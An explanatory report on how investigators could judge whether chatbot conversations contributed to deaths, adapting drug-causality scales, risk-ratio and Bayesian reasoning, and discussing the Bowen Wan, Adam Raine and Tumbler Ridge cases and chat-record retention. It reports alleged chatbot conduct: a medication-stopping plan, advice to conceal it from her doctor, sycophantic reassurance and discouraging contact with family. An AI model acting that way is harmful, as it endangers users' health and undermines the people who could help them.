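The top two categories depend on what happens when the patient stops taking the drug, and the expert may also want to know whether the reaction came back when the patient took it again before choosing "certain". A death rules out both tests. Most suicides also have other plausible explanations, so "possible" is usually the highest category an expert can justify.

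A transcript may partly substitute for restarting a drug to see whether a reaction returns. It might show that someone stopped using a chatbot for three weeks, slept better and saw friends, then got worse after going back to it. This would be much weaker evidence than a drug reaction that returns with the drug, since people often go back to a chatbot because they already feel worse, or stop their medication in the same month.

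The other common method is the Naranjo scale, a list of ten scored questions. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 "doubtful". Tom's death would get two points for coming after the conversation and one because objective evidence confirms it. It would lose one because his depression and job loss could have led to it on their own. The other questions, such as whether the reaction came back when the patient took a placebo, would add no points.

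Tom's total is 2, or "possible". A man who received only good advice from a chatbot and died the next day would also score 2. The scale has no question about content because every tablet of a drug contains the same chemical, but in a chatbot case the content of the replies is most of the evidence.

Experts who use these methods also disagree. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, asked four experienced raters to judge 48 suspected reactions. The raters agreed more when using the WHO-UMC system (kappa 0.61) than when using the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo scale (kappa 0.27). With both methods, one rater tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". The raters were also unsure how to use the flowchart when the patient had died.

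The Liverpool tool's developers had found somewhat better agreement. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven raters judged 37 published cases and reached a kappa of 0.43. Verdicts also vary with the algorithm used, so Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, compared ten algorithms on the same 44 hospital cases.

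Investigators of chatbot deaths could still borrow the practice of stating what each category requires and of calling a case "unassessable" rather than guessing. A points total would make the result look more precise than it is. As in a psychological autopsy, several people should judge each case independently, and they should publish how much they disagreed.

### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal:

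- how strong it is
- whether different studies find it
- whether the exposure leads to one specific outcome
- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure brings more of the outcome
- whether a plausible mechanism exists
- whether the claim fits what else is known
- whether experiments support it
- whether similar causes have similar effects

This list is mainly a guide to general causation, though people sometimes apply it to a single death. An investigator can ask whether Tom's conversation came before his death, but cannot tell from one death whether an association is strong or recurs in different studies.

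The evidence on whether chatbots contribute to suicide is strongest for mechanism and analogy. A reply could plausibly discourage someone from calling a relative, and suicides rise after news of a celebrity's suicide. But these are also the easiest considerations to satisfy, because people can think of a mechanism for almost anything. Researchers have not yet measured how strong the association between chatbot use and suicide is, whether it grows with heavier use, or whether changing a chatbot's replies changes the number of deaths.

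### From a risk ratio to one death

If researchers did measure the association, they could turn it into a probability for a single case. The risk ratio, RR, is the risk of death among people who had a certain kind of conversation divided by the risk among similar people who did not. The probability of causation is

(RR − 1) / RR.

A risk ratio of 1.3 gives 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%. A ratio of 2 gives 1 / 2, or 50%, which is why some courts have asked for studies that show more than a doubling of risk.

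The formula counts only the extra deaths in the period studied, so it can badly understate how often an exposure hastens death. Suppose that two people a month in a high-risk group would die by suicide without chatbots, or 48 over two years. Now suppose that the conversations bring every death forward by up to two months. The two years would then also include the four deaths that would have come in the following two months, making 52. The risk ratio is 52 / 48, or about 1.08, and the formula gives

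(52 − 48) / 52 ≈ 8%.

Yet the conversations hastened all 52 deaths. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have warned about this problem since the 1980s. The formula also gives too low a figure if the conversations prevented some deaths while causing others. Investigators can therefore treat the result as a minimum if confounding has not inflated the risk ratio. A ratio of 1.3 does not show that there is a 77% chance the chatbot had nothing to do with a death.

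### Updating on a transcript

A population figure is only a starting point, because investigators also have evidence about the person. They can combine the two with Bayes' rule. They first convert the starting probability to odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. They then multiply these odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

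Suppose investigators start with a 20% probability (the numbers here are invented) that the chatbot's September reply contributed to Tom's death. They read the whole transcript and find two relevant passages. An hour after the reply, Tom wrote that he had been about to ring his sister but now would not. That afternoon, he had asked for ideas for her birthday dinner in October, which suggests that he had not yet decided to die.

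| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the reply contributed | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message about not ringing, found in a full reading | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Birthday dinner, found in a full reading | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Message about not ringing, chosen by a lawyer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Birthday dinner, chosen by a lawyer | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

From the full reading, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 75%.

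Now suppose the investigators learn that the family's lawyer searched months of chats and sent them only the two passages most helpful to the family's case. The passages are genuine, but a lawyer with thousands of messages to choose from could probably find something similar even if the reply had made no difference. The last two rows of the table allow for this, and the odds fall to 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.45, or a probability of 31%.

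The same correction would apply if a company chose the messages to make its chatbot look good. The remedy is to read everything, which might bring the figure back to 75% or might reveal five earlier times when Tom said he would ring his sister and never did.

The result also depends on the starting probability. With the evidence from the full reading, a starting probability of 5% would rise to 39%, and one of 50% would rise to 92%. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the passages are independent evidence, but two messages from the same day may not be independent. With so many rough inputs, investigators shouldn't report 75% as a measurement. But to do the calculation, they have to state their assumptions, and they can then see which ones they most need to check.

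### Looking for traces of rival explanations

Investigators can use the same logic without numbers. Political scientists who study single events, such as the outbreak of a war, use a method called process tracing. They list the rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it.

If an explanation is true, some traces are almost certain to exist, so their absence is strong evidence against it. For example, if the September reply contributed to Tom's death, he must have read it. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass through the hoop to remain plausible. Passing is only weak evidence for the explanation, since Tom could have read the reply and ignored it.

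Other traces would be hard to explain if the claim were false. A note in Tom's handwriting, saying that he had wanted to hear his sister's voice but it was kinder to leave her in peace, would be a "smoking gun". Such a note would strongly support the claim, but its absence would hardly weaken the claim, because few people leave one.

Finding no trace counts as evidence only if someone looked where a trace would be. Police found nothing of note on Julian Sweeney's devices, but they had not opened the photos and videos on his iPad.

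### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan's death is unusual among AI-implicated deaths because investigators can physically check much of the causal chain. Wan was 31, lived in Seattle and had severe epilepsy. The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes a phone call in early February 2026 in which she told her father that she was cutting her dose, then suddenly fell silent. He waited at least two minutes, longer than in any earlier seizure he remembered. According to the Times, she described the episode to ChatGPT the next day, and it told her not to worry so much about her health.

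Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. According to the complaint, as described in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she was taking 400 mg a day of lamotrigine, a seizure drug, and from 16 January she followed a plan by GPT-4o to reduce this to zero in about 25 days. She died on or about 12 February. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, but its statement did not address whether the plan contributed to her death.

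The parents' claim is true only if ChatGPT gave her the plan, she followed it, and the lack of the drug led to her death. The claim also requires that, without ChatGPT, she would have kept taking the drug or stopped it more safely.

The plan is the best documented part. According to 凤凰网科技's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times investigation, the reporters had her complete chats from February 2023 until her death, more than 270,000 messages. They still chose which messages to quote, but they were not limited to passages a lawyer had selected.

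A blood test supports the claim that she had taken little or no lamotrigine in her last days. The complaint gives a postmortem level of 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. Levels can change after death, and this one cannot show when she began to cut down. In adults who take no interacting drugs, lamotrigine levels halve about every 25 hours. If her level on the full dose had been 8, to take an invented figure, it would have fallen to 0.64 less than four days after she suddenly stopped. Investigators would therefore need the doses she reported to ChatGPT and the tablets left in her flat to tell whether she cut down gradually or abruptly.

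The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, or SUDEP. Doctors use this term when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and an autopsy finds no other explanation. Such deaths often follow a seizure, but the diagnosis does not require proof of one or explain why one happened.

She was giving up a drug that seemed to be helping, with no replacement and without her doctor's knowledge, and this was probably a greater danger than the speed of the plan. The drug's US label warns against stopping abruptly and recommends a reduction over at least two weeks, and the plan took longer than that.

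Here, unlike in suicides, there are trials from which to calculate a probability of causation. In 2011 Ryvlin and colleagues pooled more than 100 trials in which people whose seizures had resisted treatment added either a new drug or a placebo to their existing ones. The rate of SUDEP was 0.9 per 1,000 people a year on an effective dose and 6.9 on a placebo. That is a ratio of about 7.7, which gives

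(7.7 − 1) / 7.7 ≈ 87%.

These trials had few deaths, so the true ratio could be much lower, and the people on a placebo were not coming off a drug, as she was. But the figure is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that she would have lived if she had stayed on lamotrigine.

It does not cover the chance that she would have stayed on lamotrigine without ChatGPT, and the evidence on that conflicts. Her father knew that she had sometimes changed her medication herself. She thought lamotrigine slowed her speech and thinking, and she had job interviews ahead because Amazon was eliminating her role. In 2025, she had asked ChatGPT whether she could split tablets of a different drug without telling her doctor, and it had said yes. So she was already considering hiding a change from her doctor, but ChatGPT had also already approved of doing so.

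Other evidence suggests that she could have been persuaded to keep taking the drug. She saw a doctor on 29 January, 13 days into the plan. According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised her beforehand not to mention the plan, and she declined a blood test that would probably have revealed it. After she reached zero, 凤凰网科技 reports, she asked whether she should go back on the drug and slow down, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. She would have been less likely to ask if she had been determined to stop taking the drug regardless of advice.

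If there was a 60% chance that she would have stayed on the drug without ChatGPT, the chance that ChatGPT contributed would be about 52% (0.60 × 0.87). With a 40% chance, it would be about 35%. These starting figures are guesses, but they show that the answer depends mainly on her intentions, which several tests could clarify.

| Test | Would support the parents' claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
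| Messages before 16 January | ChatGPT suggested stopping or dismissed her doubts | She had already decided to stop and worked out a schedule |
| Leftover tablets and pharmacy records | They match the plan's doses | She stopped earlier or faster than the plan |
| Drug levels along a strand of hair | Steady use until January | Earlier gaps when she stopped on her own |
| Seizures mentioned in calls and messages | They became longer or more frequent as the dose fell | They were as bad on the full dose |
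| Full autopsy and toxicology | No other cause, and signs of a seizure | Heart disease or another drug |
| Her doctor's evidence | A low blood level on 29 January would have led to action she was likely to accept | She had refused similar advice before |

The hair test could be particularly useful because hair grows about a centimetre a month and keeps a rough record of the drugs a person has taken. Williams and colleagues used it in 2006 and found that drug levels varied more in people who had died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) than in living patients.

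Investigators should also consider each missed opportunity separately. By the time she asked about restarting the drug, she may have had only a day or two to live. One more tablet might not have worked in time, but advice to call a doctor at once might have saved her. Honest advice before the appointment on 29 January would have left two weeks to act. On the published evidence, ChatGPT probably contributed to her death, but that judgement could be reversed by a message showing that she had firmly decided to stop taking the drug before she asked ChatGPT for a plan.

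### The same questions about Adam Raine

Nobody disputes the physical cause of Adam Raine's death, so ChatGPT's role depends on how its replies affected his behaviour. Blood levels and drug trials can't help to establish that.

His parents allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people he loved, Bloomberg Law reported. If they are right, his calls and messages to friends and relatives should have declined after his conversations with ChatGPT became more personal, and he should sometimes have withdrawn soon after it encouraged him to. If illness and home schooling isolated him first, the decline should have begun earlier. Phone records could help distinguish these explanations, though both could be partly true.

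The exchange about leaving a sign of his plan in his room allows a more precise test. ChatGPT's request could have made a difference only if he kept the sign hidden afterwards, and the published passages do not show whether he did.

By OpenAI's count, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If he ignored every one of those directions, another might have made no difference. But in this exchange he already wanted someone to find out, and it may take less influence to talk a person out of an intention than to create one. Until someone establishes what he did next and how his family would have responded, the evidence justifies finding only that the exchange possibly contributed to his death.

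### An illustrative scale

The scale below adapts the drug categories to chatbot deaths. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

| Level | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unassessable | Key evidence, such as the transcript or the cause of death, is missing, and nobody can obtain it | Charlotte Leader, whose cause of death is unknown |
| Unlikely | A full transcript, and good evidence that the person had settled on the act beforehand or did not rely on the replies | Tom, if a notebook showed that he had chosen the day in August and decided to ring nobody |
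| Possible | Genuine, dated replies that could have influenced the person, with other explanations that fit about as well | Adam Raine |
| Probable | A full transcript, evidence from outside the chat that the person acted on the replies, and rival explanations that investigators have checked and found weaker | Bowen Wan, if the reported chats and blood level prove accurate |
| Established contribution | All of the above, plus strong independent evidence of what the person would otherwise have done, and agreement among raters who worked separately | No publicly known case |

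Investigators would also need a temporary label, like "conditional" in the WHO-UMC system, for cases where a court may still order the release of records. Most of the ChatGPT lawsuits would get this label for now.

The highest level is hard but possible to reach. Tom's transcript might show that on three earlier nights the chatbot urged him to ring his sister, and that he rang her each time and felt better. Her phone records could confirm the calls. If on a fourth night the chatbot advised him not to ring her and he died, the four nights would come close to a controlled comparison within one person.

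The designers of such a scale should test it for hindsight bias before anyone uses it. They could give raters transcripts from people who died and from equally distressed people who survived, with each transcript cut off at the same stage and the outcome withheld. If raters found harmful influence equally often in both groups, their judgements about the deaths would deserve little trust.

### How sure an investigator needs to be

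The right threshold depends on what follows from the finding. One way to set it is to compare the cost of acting wrongly with the cost of wrongly doing nothing. Acting makes sense when the probability exceeds

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing).

A safety warning should have a low threshold. If missing a real danger would be 19 times as bad as issuing a needless warning, the threshold is a 1 in 20 (5%) chance that the danger is real. A warning also concerns future users, so a regulator could base one on several "possible" cases that share a pattern without deciding any of them. But a needless warning could lead a company to make its chatbot end every conversation about suicide, which could harm people who have nobody else to talk to.

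In a claim for damages, wrongly making a company pay and wrongly denying a family compensation are usually treated as equally bad, so the threshold for finding causation is 50%, roughly the balance of probabilities. In a criminal trial, the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. Prosecutors would usually also have to prove what a particular defendant knew or intended, which evidence about the chatbot's effect on the user cannot show.

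The threshold for a causal finding is harder to set for an inquest. An inquest is meant to learn from a death, which favours a low threshold, but a public finding can damage a company or hurt a family. English law handles this sensibly, because a coroner who cannot find that a product probably contributed to the death can still send a prevention report if the product is dangerous.

If the threshold varies, the public may not notice the difference. Newspapers could report a warning based on a 10% chance as proof that a chatbot killed someone, and a company could present an acquittal as proof that it did not. Investigators can reduce this risk by publishing how strong they judge the evidence to be and leaving each institution to apply its own threshold. Bowen Wan's death could then justify a warning about medication advice while a jury decides whether her parents have proved their case.

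## Records, retention and access that attribution would need

Investigators need the full transcript to rate a chatbot's contribution as "probable" or higher, and they need much more than that to replay a conversation. The company's computers create most of this evidence automatically during the chat, and some of it is normally deleted within 30 days. In some deaths, the most important record may be a discussion between company employees that the user never knew about.

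### What the record should contain

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Complete messages, with times, images and voice | What did each side write or say, and how long before the death? |
| Deleted and temporary chats | Did the person hide or discard part of the conversation? |
| Memory contents | What from earlier chats could have influenced this reply? |
| System instructions | How had the company told the model to respond to talk of suicide? |
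| Model version and sampling settings | Which model wrote the reply, and can a tester run it again? |
| Safety classifier scores | Did the company's software detect danger at the time? |
| Warnings shown | Did the app show the person a helpline notice, and when? |
| Human reviews | Did an employee read the messages, and what did he or she decide? |
| Account age data | Did the company think the user was a child? |

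Even the messages are hard to collect in full. In ChatGPT, a user can edit an earlier message or ask for a new answer, which splits the conversation into branches. A printout of one branch could omit a harmful reply, or a protective one that the person read and rejected. An app may also show a helpline notice outside the chatbot's text, and anyone who counted warnings from the text alone would miss it.

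System instructions are hidden text that the company places before the user's first message, and sampling settings control how much chance affects the choice of each word. Memory is the information that a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next. Suppose Tom complained about his sister in July, and the chatbot saved a note that she made him feel worse. That note might help explain why the chatbot discouraged him from ringing her in September, but an investigator who had only the September conversation would not see it.

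Age data should include the birth date the user gave, any age the company estimated from the user's behaviour, and the safeguards it applied as a result. If a company treated a 15-year-old as an adult, investigators would want to know whether the child had lied about their age or the company had ignored signs of it.

### What companies keep

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then normally erases it within 30 days. Sophie Rottenberg's friend could find her log months after her death because Sophie had not deleted it. If Sophie had deleted it on her last day, OpenAI would probably have erased it long before anyone looked.

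Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, so a relative who searches the phone will not find them. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. These chats can still draw on existing memories if the user leaves personalisation on, so investigators also need to know whether it was on.

When someone uses an OpenAI model through another company's app, OpenAI removes the messages from its logs after 30 days, and it offers some business customers zero data retention. The app's maker may then hold the only copy. Universities and large employers that buy ChatGPT decide how long to keep their users' chats.

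The entries below for Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI describe their published terms as of late 2025.

| Company | Saved chats | Deleted or temporary chats | After the user dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | No tool for naming someone to receive them |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default, which the user can change | Up to 72 hours for temporary chats | A user can name people in advance to receive account data, and relatives can apply |
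| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days for deleted chats | No dedicated tool apparent |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No fixed period | No fixed period | A Facebook user can name a "legacy contact", who cannot read private messages |
| Character.AI | No fixed period | No fixed period | No dedicated tool apparent |

Google and Anthropic keep some material for longer. Google could keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer had seen it, but it separated the chat from the user's account, so an investigator might be unable to link it to the person who died. Anthropic could keep messages its software had flagged as breaking its rules for two years, and their safety scores for seven years. After two years, an investigator might learn that a conversation had looked dangerous but be unable to read it.

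None of the five companies appears to have publicly promised to keep the whole record, including the warnings shown and the system instructions in force on a given day. Their terms also change often. ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*, a page on a site that tracks such documents, counted 30 changes at OpenAI in 30 days. Investigators therefore need the terms that applied when the person died, which may differ from those online when they begin work.

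### Why a retired model can make replay impossible

A model's behaviour depends on its weights. If a company deletes them, nobody can reconstruct them from transcripts, and training a new model on the same data would produce somewhat different weights. Investigators could still judge whether a reply was harmful, but they could no longer measure how often the original model would have given it.

A company that retires a model may keep a copy after it stops offering the model to the public. OpenAI said that Bowen Wan had used a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, which does not rule out that the company kept a copy. But outsiders would depend on OpenAI to find the right version and run it, and OpenAI is the defendant in her parents' lawsuit.

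Investigations often take longer than models stay in use. OIPC's *Newsroom*, the news page of British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner, lists the start of a joint Canadian investigation into ChatGPT in May 2023 and its findings in May 2026. OIPC explained that the regulators focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began, and did not assess later ones. JBizNews' *OpenAI Broke Canadian Privacy Law Building ChatGPT, Regulators Rule* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had retired both. The regulators were examining how OpenAI handled personal data, and much of that evidence was in documents, but an investigator who wanted to replay a conversation from 2023 would have needed the models themselves.

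Investigators need a snapshot of the exact model version involved, because one product name can cover several versions. GPT-4o changed several times, and its sycophantic update of April 2025 lasted only a few days. ChatGPT can also pass a sensitive message to a different model from the one the user chose, so a single conversation may require several snapshots. Each snapshot has to include the hidden instructions and filters as well as the weights.

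Keeping a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Running an old model costs more, because engineers have to keep its software working and set aside expensive chips for it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Investigators could benefit from this promise, though Anthropic made it for other reasons, including research and the possible welfare of the models.

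### The Tumbler Ridge review

A mass shooting in Canada shows why investigators may need a company's internal records as well as the chatbot conversation. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

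OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. A lawsuit cited in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning". The company deactivated the account, but she opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police and did not, according to *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (The Associated Press, 2026). According to press reports, about a dozen employees debated the matter before the company's leaders decided that the activity did not show a credible or imminent plan.

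The people suing OpenAI give a different account, alleging that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One alleges, "on information and belief", that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman ratified it. The "or" suggests that the lawyers do not know who decided.

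Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any part. In his published remarks, he did not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

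OpenAI's records could settle much of this dispute. An investigator would need the original alert, the messages that reviewers read, their written recommendation and the rule they were applying, as well as who made the decision, when and why. Some of these records may be emails or workplace messages, which companies often delete on a schedule. A company has to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but OpenAI may not have expected one until the shooting, eight months after the review. There is no public evidence that it lost any records.

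Even a complete record of the review would not show that a call to the police would have saved anyone. British Columbia's government alleges in its own suit that one call "could have prevented the tragedy", but in a civil case it would normally have to show that a call probably would have done so. Whether it would have depends on what the RCMP already knew about her, what officers could lawfully have done in June 2025, and whether their actions would still have made a difference the following February. Records from her second account also matter because they could show whether ChatGPT encouraged or helped her after the ban, and whether OpenAI could have recognised her.

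Canadian authorities have struggled to get records from OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI refused the provincial government's request for the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). When the province sued, the company said it remained committed to working with governments and police. British Columbia's privacy commissioner then ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment on the challenge, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

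Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking a US judge to send the lawsuits to British Columbia. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that much of the evidence about causation is there, where a California court cannot compel it. That argument is reasonable for evidence from police officers, doctors and teachers. But the records of OpenAI's own review are presumably in California, and the company was resisting a Canadian regulator's order for at least some of its documents.

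On 3 December, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to show compelling reasons for sealing the logs. Mother Jones magazine had already published some of the exchanges, partly from unnamed sources, and readers will be able to check many of these against the logs. Corley also wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor", so the account's age data is important. The reported order does not cover the staff debate.

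No inquest or public inquiry is known to have obtained the review records. In March, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest with a jury. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that it will examine the part AI played. BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026) says details of its timing will follow the investigative phase. The inquest has to wait for the police investigation, and CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* quotes Baidwan acknowledging "somewhat of a backlog". The RCMP investigation was still "active and ongoing" in July, according to *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (Hitchins, 2026), and it had not ended by December. An opposition politician called for a public inquiry in March, but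 the government does not appear to have set one up.

### Who can get the records

A relative who can open the dead person's account can usually read the saved chats, and may be able to download them. Companies can produce such files quickly. In 2024, OpenAI received 1,633,986 requests from users around the world for their data, denied 534 of them, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). But a download is unlikely to include safety scores or employees' notes.

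Without the password, a family usually needs to go through the estate's legal representative. Most US states have adopted RUFADAA, a model law on digital property that gives priority to any choice the user made through a company's own tool, then to the user's will, and then to the company's terms. According to veda.ng, a personal website, OpenAI has no such tool, and a will granting access to someone's Gmail does not by itself cover ChatGPT. Someone who wants relatives to read the chats should therefore say so explicitly in the will.

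Corley's ruling may remove one obstacle for estates and foreign coroners seeking records. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, the US law that Google cited when it refused a British coroner, and Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her decision does not bind other judges, and a company with better arguments might persuade one of them that the Act does apply. Even if other judges agree with her, estates and coroners will still need someone with the power to make the company comply.

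The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does not cover the dead, but member states can make their own rules. France and Italy, for example, let relatives exercise some of a dead person's data rights. An investigator's access to a European user's chats may therefore depend on which country the person lived in.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. But most chatbots fall outside the high-risk category, which is also why few of their makers have to report a user's death under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Even when the logging rule applies, it does not require every log to include the full text of a conversation. Makers of general-purpose models must separately document how they built and tested a model, which could help investigators understand a snapshot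 of the model but would not give them a transcript.

Researchers have a better route to data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It lets vetted researchers request data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their work must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

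The Act does not clearly cover chatbots. It defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not spread to the public. ChatGPT's search function looks more like a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of it in 2025. Even if the Commission treats it as a very large search engine, researchers may not get access to conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web. They have a stronger case for data on Meta AI, because it is built into Facebook and Instagram, which are already designated as very large platforms. Article 40 is designed for studying patterns of risk, so a family or coroner could not use it to learn about one death.

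### The case against keeping more

Judge Wang's preservation order in the copyright suit required OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the programmer Simon Willison called this "very worrying". The order affected people with no connection to the case, many of whom had chosen not to leave a record.

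Altman responded by calling for an "AI privilege", as VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* reports. He compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The comparison supports strict limits on who may read the chats, but not deleting them, because doctors have to keep notes for years. After a patient dies, the estate can usually waive the privilege, and a coroner can often obtain the notes.

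People might also confide less if they knew that an investigator could read their chats after their death. That could be dangerous for someone who confides in nobody else, and researchers do not appear to have measured the effect. Some people may worry more about their parents reading the chats than about a coroner reading them. Sealing the records from relatives by default might therefore keep users willing to talk, but families would strongly object if the chats held the only explanation of a death.

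The people a user wrote about also have an interest in privacy. Corley noted that the sealing dispute had been open for more than a month without anyone in British Columbia asserting such an interest. But friends or former partners cannot object to passages they do not know exist. Someone independent should check a transcript for third parties' secrets before anyone publishes it.

Any store of intimate conversations is also a target for thieves and blackmailers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even the company could not read them. This would protect living users, but after a death, OpenAI might have only encrypted text to hand over. Investigators would need the person's unlocked phone or a key the person had left with someone. The company also said it would build automated systems to detect safety issues, so the safety scores from those systems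 could become the only readable evidence it held.

### A narrower way to preserve evidence

A company could keep its normal deletion schedule for living users and preserve an account only when it receives notice of a death. A coroner, medical examiner, police officer or relative would send the notice, and the company would freeze every record in the list above without showing it to anyone. Britain already has a similar power for children's data. In a killing, the police would also send a notice for the suspect's accounts.

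Sending the notice quickly would matter more than establishing the facts first. If it arrived within a week of the death, most chats the person deleted in their last three weeks should still exist. Coroners would therefore need to send notices routinely after sudden deaths, before anyone suspected a chatbot. A malicious or mistaken notice about a living person would do little harm, since it would only delay deletion, and the company could lift the hold once it learned the user was alive.

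The burden looks modest. If OpenAI received a notice for each of the roughly 49,000 suicides a year in the United States, the notices would equal about 3% of the requests for users' data it handled in 2024, though each would need more checking. Wan's 270,000 messages, at an assumed 1,000 characters each, would take up about 270 megabytes. If all 49,000 people had written as much, their text would take up about 13 terabytes, and images and voice recordings would add more.

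OpenAI has already built something similar to a sealed store. While Wang's order was in force, OpenAI kept the preserved data separately and allowed access only to a small, audited legal and security team. That protects the data from most employees and outsiders, but a family would still have to trust the company not to alter it.

Tamper-evident records would reduce the need to trust the company. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. Each day, the company could combine its new records with the previous day's string, calculate a new string and send it to an outside body. If anyone later altered a message, the strings recalculated from that day's records onwards would no longer match those the outside body held. The method cannot show that a record was complete or accurate when the company first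 made it.

An independent custodian could hold the frozen records, or the key to them, and decide who sees what. It might give a coroner the whole transcript, a family the parts that concern them, and researchers a version without identifying details. Investigators could give these messages more weight than quotations in a complaint, because neither the company nor the family's lawyers would choose the excerpts. The custodian would need strict security and a legal duty to refuse requests made out of curiosity. No chatbot company appears to have such an arrangement.

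A custodian also cannot preserve reasons that nobody wrote down. If managers decide in a phone call not to alert the police, the company will have the chat transcript and safety scores but no record of why they made that decision. Companies would need to require whoever makes such a decision to record it the same day, with the evidence considered and the names of those who disagreed.
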